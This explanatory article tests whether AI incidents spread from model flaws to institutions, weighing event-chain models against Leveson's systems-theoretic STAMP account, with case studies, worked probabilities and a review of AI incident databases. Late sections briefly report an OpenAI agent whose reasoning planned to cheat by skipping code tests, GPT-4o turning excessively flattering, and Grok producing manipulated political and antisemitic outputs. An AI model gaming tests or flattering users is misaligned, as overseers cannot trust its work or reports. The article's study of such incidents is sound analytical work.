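# Do Real AI Incidents Spread from Model Flaws to Institutions?

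## What is a cascade from a model flaw to an institution?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or, under some definitions, near harm. Researchers collect public reports of these incidents in databases and try to work out their causes. In one common account, an incident starts with a flaw in an AI model and spreads to the person who relies on the model's output, then to that person's organisation, and finally to an institution such as a court or police force. A rival account, from safety engineering, attributes incidents to weak control over the whole system of people, software and rules.

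An invented example shows how the first account works. A junior analyst at a consultancy is writing a report on housing for a city council, and asks a chatbot how many homes in the city stand empty. The chatbot answers 4,200, a figure that no survey produced, and the analyst copies it into the report. A manager approves the report without checking the figure. The council, believing that the city has homes to spare, cancels a building programme, and families who would have had a flat stay on the waiting list.

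The false figure is a model failure, meaning a wrong or unsafe output or action that comes from the model itself. A cause or an effect can lie at any of four levels:

- the model, here the chatbot
- the individual who uses the model's output or acts on it, here the analyst
- the organisation that builds or deploys the system, here the consultancy
- the institution, a body on whose authority or public trust people outside it depend, here the council (courts, police forces, regulators and health systems are others)

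A body's level depends on its role at each step, so the same body can be at two of these levels. If the council had run the chatbot itself, it would have been the deploying organisation when its staff took the figure and the institution when it cancelled the programme.

If the manager had caught the false figure, nobody would have lost a home, but the episode might still count as an incident, depending on the definition. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) cites an international workplace safety standard that defines an incident as anything at work that could or does cause injury or ill health, and an accident as an incident that does. The review, written for radiation oncologists, uses the two words interchangeably, on the grounds that luck at the last step does not change the causes.

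According to the cascade model, harm starts with a model failure and passes in order through the individual, the organisation and the institution. This combines a claim about where harm begins with a claim about the route it takes. The housing story supports the claim about the route, since a false figure passed from a chatbot to a council. But suppose the consultancy had dismissed its fact-checker a month earlier and told analysts to use the chatbot to save time. The events in the story would be the same, but it would no longer be obvious that the harm began with the chatbot.

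### Dominoes and Swiss cheese

The cascade model is a kind of event-chain model, which treats an accident as a sequence of events in which each causes the next. The best-known early example dates from the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, pictured an accident as five falling dominoes. In order, they are the worker's social environment and ancestry, a personal fault such as forgetfulness, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Removing any one domino keeps the later ones standing. Wong and Pawlicki point out that everything after the first domino concerns the person at the machine, which suited an age of mass production and standardised work.

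The psychologist James Reason proposed a different model in 1990, after industrial disasters such as Chernobyl had shown how much could go wrong far from the shop floor. In his Swiss cheese model, an organisation has several defences between a hazard and a victim, each with holes like a slice of cheese. The holes open, close and shift, and harm gets through when they line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a mistake by a nurse or a pilot. Others are latent conditions left by earlier decisions about equipment, staffing or training. Reason advised targeting the latent conditions, because one flaw in a training programme can cause many different mistakes. In the housing story, the manager's approval is one slice and any review by the council is another.

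Wong and Pawlicki class Heinrich's and Reason's models as linear because each traces an accident along a line from a starting factor to the injury. Heinrich's line starts in society and Reason's usually reaches back to management, and both end with a person getting hurt. The cascade model of AI harm runs the other way, from a technical component outward to management and society. Its chain structure comes from the older models, but they give no particular reason to put the faulty component first.

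### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for more than twenty years that chains of events are the wrong way to explain accidents in complex systems. Her first objection, made in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004), is that an investigator can always add an earlier event, so the "initiating event" is only where the investigator stopped looking. Investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop at the first person or thing they can hold responsible.

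Investigators also choose how to link the events. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot near Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to use an approach named Rozo and then typed the letter R into the flight computer. R was the code for another radio beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes those two events, but Leveson lists seven ways to connect them. Among them are that the pilot did not verify the new course, that the chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon, that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate codes, and that there was no worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each one fully explains the sequence, so which one is called "the cause" may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

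Leveson's main example is the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people. A chain of events for Bhopal might start with a worker who washed out some pipes without inserting a safety disk. Water then reached a tank of toxic chemical, the contents reacted violently, and the wind carried the gas into the city. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes what such a chain leaves out. The company had switched off the refrigeration unit to save money, and managers had raised the temperature alarm from 11 to 20 degrees Celsius to match. They had also halved the maintenance and operating staff and eliminated the job of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Two years before the leak, a company audit had warned that workers were cleaning filters without the disks. Leveson argues that, with the plant in that state, some other mistake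 would have set off the disaster if this one had not.

Event chains therefore tend to emphasise causes close to the loss, usually a broken part or an operator's mistake. They tend to leave out systemic causes, such as cost-cutting or a poor safety culture, because these affect events only indirectly. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies this point to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He warns that event chains isolate technical factors and operator errors and so hide what could prevent the next accident.

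The objection applies more to Heinrich than to Reason, whose latent conditions are systemic causes under another name. *Engineering a Safer World* still faults Reason for describing the alignment of holes as a very unlikely coincidence. At Bhopal the refrigeration unit, the vent scrubber, the flare tower and several instruments were all out of action together, and Leveson attributes this to shared management and engineering decisions rather than bad luck. Wong and Pawlicki add that linear models can't represent how influence in an organisation runs both ways. For example, a frontline worker makes a mistake because management wrote a bad procedure, but management wrote it partly because frontline workers had not reported earlier mistakes.

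Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is the main systems-theoretic approach, meaning one that explains accidents by inadequate control over a whole system. A controller may be a person, a program, a company or a regulator. It acts on whatever lies below it, gets feedback, and decides what to do next using its picture of the situation, which may be wrong or out of date. A control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, with actions going down and feedback coming up. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even when no part has failed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2014 reactor explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. An automatic device closed a line to keep liquid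 out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this trapped the gas that was building up pressure. STAMP is the basis for two methods, STPA for finding hazards in advance and CAST for analysing an accident afterwards. In the housing story, this approach means asking who was responsible for verifying figures, how the manager could have known that this one came from a chatbot, and how the council would have found out that it was false.

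The two accounts are partly compatible. Leveson states in the 2026 paper that STAMP includes chains of failures and goes beyond them. A systems theorist can accept that a false figure passed from a chatbot to an analyst to a council. The two sides disagree about whether that sequence explains the harm.

### Cascades proposed for AI

Writers on AI use "cascade" to mean several different things. Four proposals published between 2022 and 2026 each cover only part of how a flaw spreads from a model to an institution.

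The oldest grew out of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harms and failures of AI systems in use. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed a scheme for labelling its entries with their likely technical causes, and wrote that it covers a "cascade of interrelated incident factors". These factors are the system's goal, the method behind it and the technical reason it failed. Annotators take them in that order because each is harder to determine than the last. News reports nearly always reveal what a system was for, and often how it worked, but outsiders seldom learn exactly why it failed. So annotators infer the later factors from the earlier ones, with help from similar incidents and experts. This cascade is a sequence of inferences rather than a path along which harm spreads, and it does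 not include users, organisations or institutions.

The first results don't fit well with explanations that trace an incident to a single flaw. Annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each of an initial 41 incidents. They also marked slightly more than half of their labels as "potential" rather than "known", so some of those causes may not be real. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents usually have many kinds of cause, and planned to add perspectives from outside engineering.

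A working paper from June 2026 comes much closer to the cascade model. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, describes four layers of risk for an organisation that takes advice from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots:

1. A recommendation that rests on mere correlation proves wrong. Staff can see the failure and correct it.
2. The organisation acts on a false belief about what causes what, and may end up worse off than before.
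3. The reasoning of AI agents becomes hard to trace, and errors accumulate without an identifiable source.
4. "The AI decided" becomes an excuse that blurs responsibility, and the organisation loses some of its ability to notice and correct its own mistakes.

Okumura fairly calls this sequence a theoretical extension beyond the study's data. The data come from 480 trials on four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model received six business scenarios containing a correlation too weak to support any causal conclusion. When the question had an academic framing, 91.7 to 100 per cent of each model's answers withheld causal judgement and explained why. When the same material came with a request for practical advice, only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent did. No organisation took part, so the trials provide evidence about only the first step of the cascade.

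Even that first step is hard to attribute to the model alone. The missing caution is a model failure by the definition above, since the output is unsafe to act on, but the user's wording did much to cause it. The models gave the cautious answer when the question was framed differently. Okumura's top layer also covers only the organisation, so the sequence includes no court, regulator or other outside institution.

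*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into eleven technical layers, from hardware and electrical power at the bottom, through data and models, to AI agents that plan and coordinate at the top. It proposes that failures can cascade up or down these layers, or grow through feedback loops. In its example of a bottom-up cascade, a badly calibrated vibration sensor on a train feeds noisy data to a model, the model predicts defects that do not exist, and the railway reschedules trains unnecessarily. In a top-down cascade, AI agents bidding in an electricity market follow strategies that overload the control software and destabilise the grid beneath it. In a feedback loop, a medical model trains on its own outputs and a small bias grows with each round.

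The train and electricity market examples are illustrations rather than investigated incidents, so they show what could happen but not how often it does. They still give reason to doubt the cascade model. The AI model is the fifth of the stack's eleven layers, so trouble can begin well below or above it. Even the bottom-up example does not climb in strict order, because data sits one layer above models and the fault has to go down before it goes up. If faults can move in both directions within the technical layers, there is no obvious reason for harm to move in only one once people and organisations are involved. Lin and Zhang do not settle that, because their stack has no layer for people, organisations or institutions.

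*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, August 2026), a review, sorts the risks of working with AI into six clusters, including misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear accountability and the loss of human skill, and maps how one can lead to another. A worker who has too many outputs to verify starts taking shortcuts and trusts the system more than it deserves. Long reliance erodes the worker's own expertise, which makes later errors harder to catch. Exhausted staff may then hand even more work to the AI, which repeats the cycle. Several of these chains start when an organisation divides up the work badly, before any model has produced a wrong answer.

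Ahmed and colleagues draw on research in healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields, and studies support many of the separate risks. The cascade model also claims that these risks lead to one another in a particular direction. Ahmed and colleagues describe the strength and direction of their proposed links as "largely untested" and call for experiments and long-term studies to check them.

### Why the answer matters

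Organisations and governments have limited money and attention for preventing AI harm, and the best use of both depends on which of the two accounts is right. If most incidents begin with a model failure, the priority should be models that fabricate and misclassify less, because each improvement prevents some initial failures for everyone downstream. If most begin with how organisations deploy and oversee AI, better models would leave the main causes in place, and the effort should go into staffing, checking, reporting and rules about where AI may operate.

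Dobbe argues for the second approach, using the example of crime-prediction software. Developers can adjust such a model until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, officers will still make more arrests there, and the arrest records can then be used to train the next version. The process both starts and ends with the institution, in this case the police, and changing only the model cannot break the loop.

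Okumura's trials offer a little evidence on the same side. Asking the model, in a one-sentence follow-up, to reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships restored caution in 71.4 to 100 per cent of the answers that had lacked it, depending on the model, without any retraining. A company could add this follow-up to its procedures, but an experiment with a single Japanese prompt cannot show that busy staff would use it or heed the result.

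Changes to deployment can also create new problems. Designers add detailed explanations of an AI system's output so that users can check it, but Ahmed and colleagues describe how these explanations may tire users and make them more likely to accept whatever the system recommends. Measures that force users to stop and think can reduce blind trust while adding to workload and stress.

A wrong diagnosis can also blame a person when the technology is at fault. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, in 1972. The crew landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and tried to stop handlers from forcing it, although investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. In March 1974 a cargo door opened in flight on a Turkish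 Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The American regulator ordered the modifications that removed the hazard only after this second accident.

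## What should incidents look like if the cascade model is right?

The housing story fits both accounts. To tell them apart, a researcher needs predictions that an incident file (the news reports, court papers, logs and company statements about one incident) could contradict.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book, collects documented incidents in which a failure in one area, such as privacy, spread to others, such as data quality. The book argues against managing each area separately because every incident in the collection crosses at least two areas. But the collection could not have included an incident that stayed within one area, so it can't test the cascade model.

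### Predictions of the cascade model

If the cascade model is right, four things should be true of incident files.

1. The model failure comes first. A file contradicts this if an earlier decision led to the wrong output or removed the check that would have stopped it.
2. The levels follow in order. A file contradicts this if harm skips a level or moves the other way, for example if a regulator's deadline leads a company to release a chatbot untested.
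3. Each level acts only through the next. A file contradicts this if the model affects the organisation directly, as when a manager waves a report through because the chatbot's prose looks professional.
4. Repairing the model would have prevented the harm. A file contradicts this if a better model would have led to the same result.

The first two predictions are about timing, so incident records with reliable dates can test them. But the records must date the causes, and some coding schemes record only where the harm appeared. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, tells its coders to record the first layer at which harm occurred. They would therefore record a wrong output that harmed the person it concerned as a problem in the system's own behaviour, regardless of any management decision that led to it.

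A defender of the cascade model could also protect the first prediction by calling every earlier decision a background condition, since a company always has a budget and a staffing plan before its chatbot gets anything wrong. The fourth prediction limits this defense, because staffing was more than a background condition if better staffing would have prevented the harm and a better AI model would not have.

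An incident can also form a neat chain without fitting the cascade model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps step-by-step routes from AI systems to six kinds of catastrophe. In one, a malicious person uses a capable model to help make a biological weapon. Chin classes this route as linear, but the initial hazard is the model's competence at doing what the user asks. Such help counts as a model failure if the definition covers every unsafe output, but not if it covers only mistakes, so a coder has to choose the definition before reading the incident file.

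### Predictions of the systems-theoretic account

If the systems-theoretic account is right, the files should look different.

1. Some harm occurs without any failed part. This prediction is in trouble if investigators find a broken component or a plain mistake behind every incident.
2. Organisational conditions precede the model failure and contribute to the harm. A file contradicts this if the model failed in an organisation with sound staffing, testing and oversight.
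3. Feedback was missing, wrong or late. A file contradicts this if the people in charge had accurate information in time to act on it.
4. Harm recurs after someone replaces the model. A file contradicts this if a new model ends the harm while everything else stays the same.

In the 2004 paper, Leveson describes an accident at a chemical plant in England that shows how the first of these can happen with software. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component,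 including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

The Moerdijk explosion illustrates the third prediction. According to Leveson, the reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots, and the operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. Feedback had also failed over a much longer period. Changes in the catalyst's composition over the years had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, but everyone at Moerdijk still believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid they were heating.

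The prediction about recurrence extends Leveson's argument that if one mistake had not set off the Bhopal disaster, another would have. A similar leak had occurred there a year earlier, without the same catastrophic consequences.

The two accounts conflict most directly over recurrence. Suppose a consultancy switches to a chatbot that fabricates half as many figures, and changes nothing else. On the cascade model, about half as many false figures should reach its clients. A systems theorist would expect a smaller improvement, and perhaps none if analysts respond to the better chatbot by checking less.

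The two accounts conflict only partly on the other predictions, and the cascade model is easier to refute. STAMP includes chains of failures, so an incident that meets all four of the cascade model's predictions is still compatible with STAMP. A critic might add that an investigator can always find some inadequate control after the event, so it is unclear whether any incident file could refute STAMP.

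### The chain as a calculation

Because the cascade model describes a sequence of steps, it is easy to put into numbers. The probability that a wrong output ends in institutional harm is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which covers only the cases that got through the step before:

P(harm | wrong output) = P(user accepts | wrong output) × P(check passes | user accepts) × P(institution acts | check passes)

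Suppose chatbots give consultants 1,000 wrong figures. The consultants accept 1 in 10, which leaves 100. Their firms' checks miss 1 in 10 of those, which leaves 10. Councils act on 1 in 5 of those 10, so 2 of the original 1,000 errors lead to a bad public decision (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002). These numbers are fictional, as are those in the other worked examples.

The formula also expresses the third prediction. It assumes that once an analyst has accepted a figure, its origin makes no further difference to the manager. Without this assumption, the probability that the check passes could depend on everything that has happened so far, including what kind of error the chatbot made.

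Even if the cascade model is right and every incident begins with a model failure, better AI models may not be the best way to prevent bad decisions. Halving the number of wrong figures reduces the bad decisions from 2 to 1, but so does halving the share that the firms' checks let through or the share that councils act on. The best place to intervene depends on which step is easiest to improve.

Real values for these probabilities are hard to find, partly because incident databases contain few of the errors that someone caught. Another reason is that reporting favours acute harms that suit the media, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes.

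### Defences that fail together

If the analyst, the manager and a reviewer at the council each miss 10% of errors independently, 0.1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. That share rises if one cause weakens several of these defences at once.

Suppose that all three defences are under deadline pressure in one fifth of cases. Each misses 40% of errors under pressure and 2.5% otherwise. Each defence still misses 10% overall, because 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1. But the share that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.025³, or about 1.3%, which is about thirteen times the 0.1% they would all miss if their misses were independent.

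| Of 1,000 errors | Missed by the analyst | Missed by the manager too | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defences | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Shared pressure | 100 | 32.5 | 12.8 |

This happens because an error that gets past the analyst probably comes from a rushed case. Rushed cases are only a fifth of the total but supply 80 of the 100 errors that the analyst misses. The manager, who is rushed in the same cases, therefore misses 32.5% of the errors that arrive instead of 10%, and the reviewer misses about 39%. An auditor who tested each defence separately would measure a 10% miss rate every time and see no sign of a problem.

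The two remedies also stop being equally effective. Halving the number of wrong outputs would cut the errors that get through from about 13 to about 6, while removing the pressure would cut them to 1 in 64,000.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how often AI safety techniques would all fail together at two extremes. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed under the same conditions, they would all fail in one case in ten, and using all ten would protect no better than using one.

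Experiments suggest that independence is hard to achieve. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output, on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence allowed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. It also reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. The models' failures also coincided, and a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have brought.

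That last result matters because the shared cause need not be organisational. If the analyst, the manager and the reviewer all ask the same chatbot whether the figure is right, a wrong answer from the model can defeat all three checks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a larger version, in which bias in one leading language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. So a file in which several defences failed together is evidence against independent steps, but it supports the systems-theoretic account only if it also shows that the shared cause lay outside the model.

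In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the risk because the product is tiny. The component figures often come from the manufacturer and assume proper maintenance, and the result gives managers a false sense of control. This is a fair criticism of how people use chain models, but a chain model can include causes of failure that components share.

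Nuclear engineers do this routinely. They use fault trees, diagrams that work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how to amend one for a plant with three similar pumps. The single box for "pump 1 fails" is replaced by four: the pump fails alone, with pump 2, with pump 3, or with both. Engineers estimate the probabilities from operating data. When an inspector finds one pump broken, they can raise the estimated risk for the others, which is the same adjustment as raising the manager's miss rate from 10% to 32.5%.

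The available data limit this approach. Bäckström and colleagues mention a refined method that would split shared failures by cause, but one of the main databases does not code causes well enough to support it. If the nuclear industry lacks that information about pumps, similar data on chatbots and their users are unlikely to be available soon.

An amended chain can include deadline pressure as a cause of all three misses, and it will then give the right total. But it still differs from the cascade model, in which the model failure comes first and each level acts only through the next. The deadline pressure existed before the chatbot answered, and it acts on several levels at once.

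### Testing one case

A researcher without good probabilities can still learn a lot from a single well-documented incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, but political scientists have long had a method for this kind of problem called process tracing, which means looking within one case for evidence that would distinguish between explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts this evidence by what it would prove.

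A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to stay in contention. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that night. Failing the test rules the suspect out, but passing it proves little, because plenty of other people were in town. Passing a smoking-gun test comes close to proof, while failing one means much less. Someone found standing over the body with a smoking gun is probably guilty, but most murderers are never found that way. Collier also describes straws in the wind, which are weak clues that only shift the odds slightly, and doubly decisive evidence, which is rare and proves one explanation while eliminating the rest.

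These are differences of degree, and Collier's 2019 addendum recommends Bayesian methods that treat them that way. Suppose a researcher thinks a hypothesis is 50% likely. In a hoop test, the evidence might exist in 95% of cases if the hypothesis were true and 50% if it were false. Finding it raises the probability of the hypothesis to 66%, and establishing that it does not exist lowers the probability to 9%. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence might exist in 30% of cases if the hypothesis were true and 2% if it were false. Finding it raises the probability to 94%, while establishing that it does not exist lowers the probability only to 42%.

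A fatal car crash in 2016 provides a hoop test. Near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. This suggests that the system normally recognised crossing lorries but missed one in difficult light. That hypothesis can survive only if the system could recognise crossing lorries at all. Dobbe quotes the American accident investigators' finding that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify the lorry, so the hypothesis fails.

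Despite the investigators' finding, the crash still involved a model failure in the broad sense, because driving into a lorry is unsafe by any standard. But the finding changes the question from why the system malfunctioned that day to why drivers could use it on a road where lorries cross. The investigators concluded that Tesla's design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods, which suggests that the problem lay partly with the organisation that built the car.

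In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Several causes were possible, including its training data. Its maker, xAI, then stated that someone had modified the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the case to show how such instructions can cause incidents. The statement is strong evidence that someone inside the organisation intervened before the model produced the bad outputs, because xAI had little reason to admit to a change that had not happened. Outsiders would have learned almost nothing if the company had stayed silent.

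Smoking-gun evidence can also implicate the model. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But outsiders rarely see such records, and sometimes even the developer has only straw-in-the-wind evidence. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

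### Asking what would have happened otherwise

The fourth prediction of each account is counterfactual. To test it, the researcher asks for each level whether the harm would still have occurred if that level had worked differently and everything else had stayed the same.

Kroll and colleagues discuss an American healthcare system that suits this test. It used a machine learning model to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care, with the cost of a patient's healthcare as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that this proxy would cause it.

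A model that predicted costs more accurately would not have helped, since even the true costs understated how ill Black patients were. An individual doctor who overrode low scores might have helped some patients, but could not have told from a low score what it had left out. The organisation would probably have prevented much of the harm by using a direct measure of illness. At the level of the institution, costs would have been a fairer guide if the health system had treated equally ill patients alike. So changes at the organisational and institutional levels would each have made a large difference.

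This conclusion depends on what counts as repairing the model. Training it to predict illness instead of cost would also have changed the model, so a defender of the cascade model could call that a repair. But if every change to a model's purpose counts as a repair, the prediction becomes very hard to contradict. A more useful definition of a repair is a change that makes the model better at the task people set for it. Under this definition, choosing the task is the organisation's decision.

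Counterfactual questions can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If an analyst consulted two chatbots and both gave the same false figure, fixing only one would have changed nothing, so the questions would suggest that neither chatbot was a cause. *AUDITA* (2026), a study of how to assign causes in incidents involving several autonomous systems, looked for this kind of harm in 42 public records on robot accidents and found none. In every accident with several failures, the failures had to combine to cause the harm.

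That is encouraging for the test, but accident records describe the causes that operated and may not show a second cause that would have operated if the first had not. Leveson's claim about Bhopal concerns such a cause. A researcher therefore has to ask both whether repairing the model would have prevented this harm and whether similar harm would have followed anyway.

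## What do AI incident records contain, and what do they leave out?

Most of these tests depend on knowing who decided what, and when. Official investigators can sometimes find this out, but few AI incidents get an official investigation. Researchers comparing many incidents usually use public databases, which rely mainly on press reports.

### How an event gets into a database

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing entry or falls outside the database's scope. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors should leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A finished entry describes the incident in about 500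 characters and names the system, its developer, its deployer and whoever was harmed, but none of these basic fields records a cause.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also gathers public reports and accepts submissions. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and its entries include the ethical issues an incident raised and how people responded.

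The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of editors to record AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that report the same event. An AI system then classifies each event and writes a short justification for the classification.

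The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, rather than collecting its own. Because both use the same entries, finding the same pattern in both is not independent confirmation.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. The total of 9,705 overstates the number of distinct incidents, because the same event can appear in all three collections and the researchers did not remove duplicates.

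Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor found 435 in January 2026 alone. The monitor's software picks up more incidents, while the database's editors produce fewer but better records. The database's figures for past years also change as editors add older incidents.

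### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that the term "AI incident" still had no consensus definition in July 2025. The incident collections differ most over near misses and harm that builds up slowly.

| Collection | Near misses | Slow or repeated harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Included if something outside the system prevented the harm | Included if reports identify a specific episode |
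| AIAAIC | Included | Fits poorly, since the definition requires a "sudden" event |
| OECD monitor | Recorded separately, as hazards | Included, since the definition covers a "series of events" |
| MIT tracker | As in the AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database |

Atherton and McGregor illustrate the rule on near misses with a robot that starts to move dangerously. The event belongs in the database if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Another rule normally excludes false statements that someone catches in a private draft. So the false housing figure would have stayed out if the consultancy's manager had caught it, but might have gone in if a reviewer at the council had caught it just before the vote.

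Slow harm can be hard to record as an incident because it may not be traceable to a particular event. Suppose a chatbot slightly understates housing need in reports to a hundred councils, and each council builds slightly too few flats. A statistical study might detect the shortfall but be unable to trace any particular decision to the chatbot. The AI Incident Database would file the study as an "issue", its category for risks and patterns that nobody has tied to an event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) admit that their definition of an incident is "eventy" and explain that they created this category because of a backlog of reports that did not fit the definition.

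Not every incident is a model failure. The AI Incident Database includes deliberate misuse, such as a scammer's use of a cloned voice, even if the cloning tool worked perfectly. In one OECD entry, people cheated in exams by using Gemini and GPT-4o through smart glasses. The harm presumably depended on the models getting the answers right. Counting every incident as a model failure therefore gives too high a figure.

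### What the labels record

Several classification schemes add information about causes or harms to these entries. Pittaras and McGregor proposed the GMF scheme (Goals, Methods and Failures) for labelling technical causes. Annotators use "known" for labels they are nearly certain of and "potential" for labels where their confidence is weaker but still above average.

Annotators who lack technical detail about an incident sensibly use similar incidents as a guide, but their guesses are then not independent. If one annotator wrongly attributes a translation error to biased training data, the next is more likely to do the same with a similar error, and a later count may find a pattern that the annotators created.

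In the version of the housing story where the consultancy dismissed its fact-checker, a GMF annotator could record a flaw in the chatbot but would have nowhere to record the dismissal.

The causal taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published AI risks, covers more than technical causes but in less detail. It classifies harms by whether a person or an AI system caused them, whether this was intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment. A careless analyst and a board that cut the budget for checks would both count as human causes, so the labels cannot distinguish individual causes from organisational or institutional ones.

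Other schemes classify the harm. The framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. A second taxonomy in the MIT repository sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains of risk.

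These schemes serve different purposes, so it makes sense for a database to use several. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that no scheme in the AI Incident Database covers every entry. None of them records the order in which several causes acted, so researchers testing the cascade model have to go back to the original reports.

### Causes that nobody reported

Those reports usually describe what a system did and whom it harmed, but seldom the company decisions that may have contributed, such as cutting testing. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. GMF annotators attributed this to "distributional bias", a technical cause. With more information, an investigator might have learned whether the bias came from the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers, which would be an organisational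 cause.

A fuller record of an incident can reveal more than technical risks. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes Carl Macrae's study of the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including technical, organisational and cultural ones. He could draw on public reports from official crash investigators, but most entries in the AI Incident Database have nothing comparable.

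A researcher who counts causes in typical entries will therefore find few organisational ones, whether or not they were rare in reality. This makes the evidence for the cascade model look stronger than it is. Technical causes are also hard for outsiders to establish, so the records can be vague about models too. They show the wrong output most clearly, and readers can easily mistake the first visible event for the first cause.

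Sometimes the organisation's decision behind an incident is public. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler soon after an update that relaxed its safety filters. According to Stanford HAI, xAI described this as a failure of content controls, while critics blamed the decision to weaken them. The record contains both the output and the earlier decision, but a coder who must assign a single cause still has to choose between these explanations.

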